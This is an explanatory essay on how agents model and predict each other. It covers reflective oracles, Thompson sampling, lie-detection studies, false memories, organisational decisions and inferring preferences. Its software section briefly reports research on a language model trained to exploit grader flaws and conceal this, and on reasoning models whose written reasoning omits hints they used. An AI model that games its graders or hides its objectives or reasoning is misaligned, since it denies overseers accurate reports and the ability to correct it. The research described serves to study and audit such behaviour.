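An agent can ask the oracle about any program it can describe, but it can't read another agent's model. It doesn't know which program it is facing and still has to learn this from play. The agents also need to share the same oracle. Suppose each of two players in Hi-lo chooses high if, according to the oracle, the other will choose high with a probability above 1/11, and otherwise chooses low. Both players choose high under one consistent oracle and low under another, so a player who consulted a different oracle from its partner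 could predict the partner's choice wrongly. The oracle therefore helps select the equilibrium, and the assumption that everyone shares it is a form of coordination.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee enough exploration either. In an unknown environment, Leike and colleagues note, even an agent that plans optimally given its beliefs may never learn to act well, like the shopkeeper who stays out of town. They prove that agents get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling instead. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If the shopkeeper did this every year, starting at 10%, they would have an 88% chance of opening at least once within 20 years, and one year in business would reveal the rival's costs. But an agent using Thompson sampling doesn't always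 play its best response, so it isn't fully rational in Kalai and Lehrer's sense.

### How close a computer could come

No computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that some are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. It may never be possible to tell whether the guesses have settled, and an agent that acts on the current guess has no general way to know how wrong that guess is.

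Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and colleagues extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). When the players know which game they are repeating, ordinary Bayesian players with these priors converge as Kalai and Lehrer described. When they don't know the game, Wyeth and colleagues rely on Thompson sampling, as in the earlier paper. They use computability mainly to answer a question in game theory, and the players still share an oracle that a real program could only approximate. The result shows that large sets of strategies with a grain of truth exist, which Nachbar's theorem might have cast doubt on, but it gives no useful limit on how long a real agent would take to learn.

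In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything they will observe. Most theories of learning instead treat an agent's choices as separate from the world it is learning about. Meulemans and colleagues' agents are uncertain about what they will do, and can learn about themselves from their own behaviour. If such an agent thinks that another agent runs a similar algorithm, what it learns about itself is evidence about the other agent, and vice versa.

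This changes which outcomes count as stable. Unlike agents in an interactive POMDP, these agents can treat their own action as evidence of what a similar agent will do, so they may cooperate as the near-copies did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anyone who rejects evidential reasoning will regard this as a mistake, so the proposal's answer to the question about mutual prediction depends partly on a disputed view of rational choice.

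The idealised versions of these agents can predict each other consistently to any depth of nesting. They start from a prior over every possible program, which no computer can use exactly. A real system could learn to predict its own actions by training on its past behaviour, which is an ordinary task for a sequence model. But the guarantees apply only to the idealised agents, and a trained model's implicit prior may give very little weight to the agents it meets, or to itself after further training.

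## How well the assumptions fit people, organisations and software

The agents in the previous section learn about each other only by playing. Real agents can sometimes learn more directly, such as by reading a face or a leaked memo, and some can change another agent's internals directly. To adapt an interactive POMDP to these cases, a modeller can treat whatever *i* can see or change as part of the physical state, as with the earmuffs. Alternatively, the modeller can include *j*'s model in the observation function if *i* can see it, or in the transition function if *i* can change it.

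### Predicting a stranger's choice

In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can tell if a stranger will cooperate. They put 99 people in groups of three, told them they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, and let each group talk for 30 minutes. Participants could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. Each then chose what to do and guessed what the other two would do. Anyone who planned to defect had a reason to pass for a cooperator, but the guesses were still right more often than chance.

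Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined them with the original and two other replications. Across all six, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for partners who defected, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.6. The results varied a lot. One of the new studies showed no sign of accuracy, and another gave an odds ratio of 4.

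A ratio of 2.2 may make only a modest difference to *i*'s estimate. Players in these studies expected too much cooperation, so *i* might plausibly predict cooperation for 70% of the people who will defect. It would then predict cooperation for about 84% of those who will cooperate. If *i* would otherwise give *j* a 60% chance of cooperating, a good impression of her raises this to 64%, and a bad one lowers it to 45%.

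People may be worse at predicting each other's choices if they don't know what to look for. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 35 groups of three talk for ten minutes before telling them that there would be a game. About two-thirds of the choices were cooperative, but the players guessed each other's choices no better than chance. Perhaps there was no decision to detect during the conversation, because the players hadn't yet heard of the game. However, Manson and colleagues cite two earlier studies of unannounced games in which at least some participants predicted their partners' choices successfully.

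People can also predict someone's choice better than chance without observing what that person is thinking. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed students for a few seconds just before they chose in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then asked people around the world to guess the choices. Guessers who saw a video did better than chance, but no better than those who saw a photo or knew only the player's gender. General beliefs about how often men and women cooperate could explain this accuracy, and an interactive POMDP already lets *i* have such beliefs.

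### Telling lies from truths

A lie depends on what the speaker believes, so someone who could reliably detect lies would have a partial view of her model. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which a total of 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements of just under a minute each, one from each of 16 speakers. The judges didn't know the speakers and had no special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%:

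| | Judged a lie | Judged the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Lies** | 47% | 53% |
| **Truths** | 39% | 61% |

Some of the difference between the rows may come from what liars choose to say, which is an action like any other. Judges did better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see her, which fits this explanation. The rest comes from signs that speakers don't choose to give. To represent those, a modeller has to make the observation function depend on *j*'s belief. So non-observability is strictly false for people, but leaving out *j*'s belief changes the probabilities in this table by at most eight percentage points.

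An accuracy of 54% is very low by the standards of the tiger problem. With growls that unreliable, an agent would need to hear 14 more from one door than from the other before it was 90% sure where the tiger was.

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) compares two explanations for these results, that judges look for the wrong signs and that liars and truth-tellers behave in much the same way. It attributes most of the difficulty to the second. This supports non-observability as an approximation, because teaching people which signs to look for wouldn't make others much easier to read. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* suggests how this could have come about. If natural selection improves people's ability to read others and their ability to mislead them at the same time, neither ability need gain an advantage.

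Even the signs people give can be hard to interpret. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive, and suggest this can happen even when the speakers are telling the truth. A nervous face may therefore show how much someone has at stake without showing what she believes.

Bond and DePaulo's figures exclude studies in which the judges knew the speakers, and more than half of the groups of judges heard speakers who had no special reason to lie well. A spouse or an experienced colleague might do better, but they would also have years of past behaviour to learn from, which the framework allows.

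### Persuasion and false memories

The earlier test for direct change was to hold everything *j* observes fixed, vary what *i* does, and see whether *j*'s model still changes. Ordinary persuasion doesn't count as direct change by this test, because an argument has no effect on someone who never hears or reads it.

False memories are a harder case. In a 1995 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of four events from their childhood, which relatives had supposedly supplied. Three of the events were real, but the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter of the participants came to remember the invented event, at least in part.

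The researchers influenced participants' memories only indirectly, by giving them an account to read. The false memories violate the assumption that *j* updates correctly on what she has observed. A Bayesian reader would treat the account as someone else's claim and allow for the chance that it was wrong, whereas a participant with a false memory treats it as something she saw herself. She is like the woman with the notebook, except that she no longer knows that anyone else could have written in it.

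The repair is therefore to change τ, the part of the belief update that describes how *j* revises her beliefs, to include this kind of mistake. The transition function can stay as it is. But the usual limits on persuasion no longer hold. The prosecutor couldn't change the judge's belief on average because the judge knew where the evidence came from. Someone who mistakes a suggestion for a memory doesn't know its source, so a persuader can change their belief on average.

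Drugs and injuries can change people directly. If *i* secretly adds alcohol to *j*'s drink and she can't taste it, she observes what she would have observed otherwise, but her judgement gets worse. A modeller can handle this like the earmuffs, by making the alcohol in her blood part of the physical state and letting her frame describe how she thinks when sober and when drunk. A blow to the head that erases her memory of the evening is more like the earlier "reset" action, because it changes her current belief. The transition function then has to include that belief.

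Some experiences also change what people want. Someone who accepts a few cigarettes may end up craving them without being given a reason to. The modeller can again keep the smoker's frame constant by including her level of addiction in the physical state and letting her rewards depend on it. This is reasonable for nicotine, which has fairly predictable effects, but less reasonable for a book that changes someone's politics, because the modeller would have to know in advance what that person would want after reading any book.

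### Rules, leaks and new management

Organisations write down many of their plans and assumptions in rules, minutes and forecasts that outsiders may be able to read. Some publish them deliberately. The US Federal Reserve, for example, publishes its officials' interest rate projections four times a year. These projections are messages, so publishing them doesn't violate non-observability. The officials can change their minds, and traders have to interpret the projections using their own model of how the Federal Reserve behaves. Outsiders learn more from a published rule if the organisation can't depart from it, but the rule then works as a commitment, like those of the leaders who move first.

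Leaked or intercepted messages can reveal what an organisation didn't mean to disclose. During the Second World War, British intelligence used captured German spies to send false reports to Germany. It could check whether the German command believed the reports by decrypting the command's messages. These messages came close to showing the command's beliefs, which the false reports influenced indirectly.

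Whether this breaks non-observability depends on who *j* is. If *j* is a single German general, messages between headquarters are part of the physical state, which is all Britain was observing, so the assumption holds. If *j* is the German command as a whole, the messages are part of how it reasoned, and the command's model has to enter Britain's observation function. The calculation is the same either way, so the modeller can choose whichever is simpler.

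Reading what everyone in an organisation believes may still not reveal what the organisation will do. Suppose three directors agree that their company should open a shop only if demand is high and costs are low:

| | Is demand high? | Are costs low? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First director** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second director** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third director** | No | Yes | No |
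| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors open the shop if they vote on each question and follow the result, but not if they vote only on whether to open it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that this problem can arise under a wide range of voting procedures. An outsider who had read all three directors' notes would still need to know which voting procedure they use. An intentional model that gives the board a single coherent belief could easily make the wrong prediction, because the majority's answers contradict each other.

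Outsiders can change an organisation's behaviour without giving it new information, by replacing the people who run it. The shopkeeper from the earlier example could buy control of the rival and appoint a manager who will tolerate competition. Opening would then be worth 4 whatever the rival's costs, before subtracting the price of the takeover.

A modeller could try the earmuff method here too, by making the manager's identity part of the physical state and having the rival's frame specify what the rival wants under each manager. The frame then stays constant, but the model can predict the wrong behaviour before the takeover. A rational agent with such a frame would welcome a takeover if the new manager's aims were easier to satisfy, whereas the manager about to lose the job would probably fight it. To predict that resistance, the modeller needs to treat the two managers as separate agents,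 or include frames in the transition function and evaluate the future by each frame's own standards.

### Having the code and reading the beliefs

Direct access is easiest to imagine with software. Suppose *j* is a program that plays the tiger problem and stores its belief as a labelled number. Someone with read and write access to the computer's memory can see that the number is 0.85 and set it back to 0.5.

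A neural network that plays the game equally well may have no such number. Its owner can see all its parameters, which are set in training, and can record its activations, the numbers the network calculates as it runs. But none of these numbers is labelled as a belief about the tiger. Researchers can look for one with a probe, a simple program trained to estimate the belief from the activations. If the probe works, the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network behaves differently.

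In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic observed and directly altered an intermediate step in the reasoning of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found activity that represented Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When they replaced this with the corresponding activity for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. However, their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

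Something that a model has learned to conceal is harder to find. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that grade such models' answers, and not to admit this when asked. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This shows that such access helps, but not how much the parameters contributed, because the training data also contained clues.

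Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, but it can leave out things that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, so such reasoning is closer to a message from the model than to a direct view of it.

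The programs that cooperated by reading each other's code were short enough for another program to analyse or simulate. For large neural networks, the evidence from 2025 suggests that someone with the parameters can sometimes observe part of what the network represents. A modeller would have to make the observation function depend on *j*'s model, but with a lot of noise.

Changing software is much easier than understanding it. Anyone with the necessary access can edit a system's stored memory, instructions or parameters. The assumption of non-manipulability can therefore fail completely even where non-observability roughly holds.

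The system can do more about some of these edits than others. If it reads its stored memories and instructions as text, an altered memory or instruction is like the altered notebook. The system can in principle doubt it, and the modeller can count the file as part of the physical state. A change to the parameters, however, alters how the system interprets everything it reads, including any warning that someone has tampered with it. Since the parameters are part of *j*'s model, the transition function has to include that model.

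### Working out a model from behaviour

Someone who can't interpret a program's parameters can still run the program and observe its behaviour. With people and organisations, observing behaviour is often the only option. If *j*'s behaviour reveals enough, *i* may be able to work out *j*'s whole model without observing it directly.

Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018), in *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, present a method for learning a model of another agent, *j*. The learning agent starts with a large sample of possible models, which can differ in *j*'s beliefs, level of reasoning, and transition, observation and reward functions. As evidence comes in, it gives more weight to the models that predicted the evidence well and replaces unlikely models with copies of likely ones. Han and Gmytrasiewicz report that this method recovered *j*'s model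 accurately and led to better results than subintentional methods.

The evidence for this was thin. Han and Gmytrasiewicz tested the method on two small problems, the tiger problem and one with unmanned aircraft. In the NeurIPS conference's published reviews of the paper, one reviewer called the results "rather inconclusive" and complained that there were no standard methods to compare them with. Some later work doesn't write out the other agent's model. In 2019, Han and Gmytrasiewicz built the belief update and the planning into a neural network, and *NestRL* replaces the explicit belief about a partner with a learned summary of the interaction.

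Even a much simpler kind of model can be hard to recover. Albrecht and Stone note that learning a finite automaton, such as the five-state controller described earlier, is NP-complete, even if an approximate answer is enough. No known method can do it in a reasonable time in every case.

The modeller also has to know roughly which factors affect the other agent's decisions. If *j* opens a door only when the last two growls she heard came from the same side, but *i* tracks only how many growls she has heard, no amount of observation will let *i* predict her well. Albrecht and Stone point out that many methods assume the modeller already knows these factors or can work them out from the history, and that predictions can be very unreliable otherwise. Early methods also assumed that the other agent's behaviour was fixed, to avoid tracking changes in it.

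### Different beliefs and preferences, same behaviour

Unlimited observation would not solve every problem, because different models can produce the same behaviour. Consider two women on their last turn in the one-agent tiger problem. Both would gain 10 from the prize and lose 1 by listening, and both really hear the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. They differ in how much they mind the tiger and in how good they think their hearing is:

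| | Loss from meeting the tiger | How accurate she thinks her hearing is | Value of opening a door after one growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 50 | 85% | 1 |
| **Beth** | 100 | 95% | 4.5 |

Both agents open a door if they have heard more growls from one side than the other, and listen if the numbers are equal. Someone who watched only their last turns could not tell them apart.

This doesn't matter to *i* as long as nothing else changes, because either model gives the right prediction. But it matters if *i* can convince them both that their hearing is only 85% accurate. Ann already knew this, so she still opens a door after one growl. For Beth, opening a door is now worth −6.5, so she listens instead. An agent that wants to influence *j*, rather than just react to her, therefore has more reason to find out which model is correct.

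Here *i* could distinguish the two women by giving them new information and watching what they do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, show that if people may be irrational, even a complete record of how they would behave in every situation doesn't settle what they want. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents its preferences, and a planner *p*, which turns those preferences into a policy π:

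$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Now define an opposite planner, −*p*, which does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A third woman could therefore behave exactly like Ann because she wants to meet the tiger and always chooses the worst way to do it. Another could have no preferences and follow fixed rules that match what Ann does.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that looking for the simplest explanation that fits, as most people would, doesn't help rule out these far-fetched ones. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Ann's behaviour. The explanation that she follows fixed rules and wants nothing contains hardly any more than that, so it is about as short as possible. The explanation that people would consider correct is probably longer, because it also has to say which of her actions are mistakes and which reflect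 her wishes.

Intentional models in interactive POMDPs avoid part of this problem by assuming that *j* is rational, which rules out the woman who gets everything backwards. But any behaviour still fits such a model if *j* is rewarded for doing exactly what she does, and the models will lead to wrong conclusions about someone who makes real mistakes. Ficici and Pfeffer could separate people's preferences from their beliefs because they made assumptions about how each affects an offer. Han and Gmytrasiewicz's method likewise depends on which models it includes and the prior probability of each.

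If several explanations match *j*'s behaviour in every situation, *i* can use any of them to predict what she will do. The choice between them matters if *i*'s own reward depends on what *j* believes, or if *i* wants to help her. For example, someone who wanted to do Ann a favour would have to decide whether she was trying to avoid the tiger or trying to find it and failing.
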